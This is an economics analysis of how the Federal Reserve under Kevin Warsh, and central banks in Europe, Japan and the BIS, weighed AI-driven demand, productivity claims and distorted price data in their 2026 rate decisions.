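Warsh was known to favour the Dallas measure, according to Fortune's *Kevin Warsh's first big press conference shines a spotlight on confusion* (2026), so some investors wondered how firmly he held to the official target. At Jackson Hole he said the target was 2% on the full PCE index. Fortune (2026) reported that Eric Winograd of the asset manager AllianceBernstein thought this corrected a mistake from Warsh's July press conference.

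Continuum Economics observes that people who want lower interest rates tend to prefer the Dallas measure, while those who want higher rates prefer measures that discard less. But the choice of measure does not fully determine anyone's position. Lorie Logan, who runs the Dallas Fed, puts trend inflation at around 2.5%, well below core PCE. She still argued for a higher interest rate because she thought inflation would otherwise stay at that level.

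In August Warsh used a simpler test, the share of goods and services in the PCE basket whose prices had risen by more than 3% over the previous year. That share was 54%, compared with about 77% at its peak after the pandemic and an average of 32% in the two decades before the pandemic. The test counts how many prices rose quickly, not how much each one rose, so an error in one of the 199 categories hardly affects it. The result made it hard to blame high inflation on a few AI products, but it cannot show whether AI was adding to demand across the economy.

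### The Fed's task forces

Warsh announced five task forces on 17 June, as the Washington Examiner's *Warsh announces five task forces to overhaul Fed* (2026) reported. They cover productivity and jobs, and the Fed's communications, balance sheet, data sources and approach to inflation. Each has three leaders from outside the Fed. The data group includes Raj Chetty, a Harvard economist known for using very large data sets, and the inflation group includes the economists Greg Mankiw and Thomas Sargent. The groups can only recommend changes, and Warsh's colleagues would probably have to approve the most important ones, according to Reuters' *Fed's Warsh taps broad group of Fed outsiders to oversee review* (2026).

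All three leaders of the productivity group have ties to companies that profit from AI. Marc Andreessen invests in them, and Asha Sharma is an executive at Microsoft. The economist Charles Jones is on leave from Stanford to work at the AI developer Anthropic. All three know the technology well, but their employers and investments benefit from optimism about it and from low interest rates.

The groups had published very little by mid-November. The Federal Reserve's *Productivity and Jobs* (2026) gives a few lines on the remit of the productivity and jobs group, which held a public conference in San Francisco on 16 November. All five groups are due to make recommendations by the end of the year, though Warsh has said that some may be late. He also said at Jackson Hole that they would have "no bearing" on current rate decisions.

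At the conference, Andreessen was less optimistic than his background would suggest. He expects AI to transform industries such as technology and media, but thinks regulation and weak competition will slow it in health care, education and housing. Productivity and growth might then rise very little, Brown (2026) reports in *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy*. If Andreessen is right, the Fed has much less room to lower rates than Warsh hoped.

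Some executives gave more encouraging examples. Max Levchin of the lender Affirm said AI had made his engineers five times as productive and cut the cost of developing new features by 80%. These are the same claim, because work that takes a fifth of the time costs about a fifth as much. The head of a large hospital group said that software for transcribing appointments saved some doctors two to four hours a day, although health care is one of the industries that Andreessen expects to change slowly. But potential output will rise only if doctors use that time to treat more patients, or hospitals need fewer doctors. Like earlier studies of single tasks, these examples do not show how much such savings will raise potential output across the economy.

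The groups on data and inflation can recommend better price data or a clearer choice of inflation measure, and the Fed could start using either within months. Their job is easier in this respect, because no recommendation can make evidence on productivity arrive sooner.

### Europe and Japan

In early July, Warsh joined Christine Lagarde of the European Central Bank (ECB), Andrew Bailey of the Bank of England and Tiff Macklem of the Bank of Canada on a panel at the ECB's annual forum in Sintra, Portugal. Most policymakers there agreed that cutting rates in anticipation of productivity gains would be risky while demand was already strong, according to The Next Web's *AI's hopes and fears take over the world's big central-bank gathering* (2026). Lagarde acknowledged that Europe was behind in AI investment and had few of the leading AI companies.

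Economic statistics are easier to interpret in countries that are behind in AI investment. If a country imports few AI servers, they hardly distort the comparison between its final sales and its GDP. AI also raises prices less. In July, Goldman Sachs expected that by the end of the year AI would add about a fifth as much to core inflation in Europe, the United Kingdom and Japan as in the United States. European households also own fewer shares than American households, so a rise in AI stocks adds less to their spending.

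The uncertainty about supply does not shrink in the same way. A German insurer can rent AI from an American data centre and become more productive without new construction in Germany. The ECB could then see productivity improve without an investment boom first. That would resemble the surprise case in the BIS model, in which inflation falls first, and it could justify lower rates in Europe while the Fed needed higher ones.

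The American boom still affects European central banks indirectly. Memory chips cost more everywhere, and higher American interest rates tend to weaken other currencies, which makes imports more expensive. Losses could also spread to other countries. The Bank of England's estimate of the largest cloud companies' exposures concerns that risk, not consumer prices.

Japan builds fewer AI data centres than the United States, but its companies supply machines and materials to chip factories worldwide. Higher prices for those products raise Japan's real income relative to its real GDP, as chip prices have in Korea, although Japan depends much less on these exports than Korea does on chips. Japan also imports nearly all of its oil and gas, so the energy shock lowers its real income. The Bank of Japan has to consider both effects, because total real income could stay flat while exporters gain and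 households lose.

For most central banks outside the United States, energy was the more urgent problem. Fed staff reported in July that inflation was above target in many foreign economies, largely because the war had raised energy and food prices. Most foreign central banks had left their rates unchanged since the Fed's June meeting.

### The BIS after July

The bulletin gave the views of four economists, but the head of the BIS, Pablo Hernández de Cos, soon made a similar argument. According to Reuters, he told a conference hosted by India's central bank on 10 September that AI makes economies harder to interpret because it affects demand, supply and financial markets at the same time, but that it does not change what central banks are meant to achieve.

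Under its current mandate, a central bank with a 2% inflation target should still aim for 2% when AI raises prices. It can take longer to get there if it expects the pressure to fade, but it cannot exclude memory chip prices from the target. Gomes would change the mandate. He thinks financial stability should rank alongside inflation and employment, and sometimes above them, because losses on badly understood AI debt could do more lasting damage than slightly high inflation.

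Hernández de Cos shares some of that concern. He compared the boom to the railway and dot-com eras and said its speed and scale called for caution, though he did not predict it would end the same way.

### Did distorted data change a decision?

There is no good evidence that distorted data changed any of the Fed's three decisions. In July, weak GDP growth could have made policymakers think the economy was slowing, but the staff had already told them that private demand was stronger.

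The September rise is a more plausible case of distorted data affecting a decision. The committee saw core inflation of 3.3%, which the old methods overstated by about 0.2 points. Under the Taylor rule, that error adds 0.3 points to the recommended interest rate, slightly more than the rise itself. But correct data would still have put core inflation more than a percentage point above target. The vote was also unanimous, and Warsh cited the stronger economy and geopolitics as well as inflation.

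The October decision was the closest, so a small difference in the data could have mattered most then. Published core inflation had just fallen to 3.0%, partly because of the BEA's new methods. The drop may have made it easier to wait, though policymakers did not give it as a reason. The new figure was more accurate, so any influence it had would have reduced an earlier distortion.

Tariffs and energy did more than AI to raise inflation above target. Goldman Sachs estimated in October that together they added twice as much to core inflation as AI did, even with measurement error counted in AI's share. The Fed was reacting to more than five years of high inflation as well as to these latest causes. Rugaber reports that in October a "vast majority" of its policymakers worried that inflation could persist after the effects of petrol prices, tariffs and the AI buildout had faded.

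AI's influence was clearest in the October pause, when officials wanted to know whether demand for AI investment would last. They could not have learned this from more accurate price indexes. The minutes list arguments but do not show which ones decided each vote. The full transcripts will give a better idea, but the Fed publishes them only after about five years.
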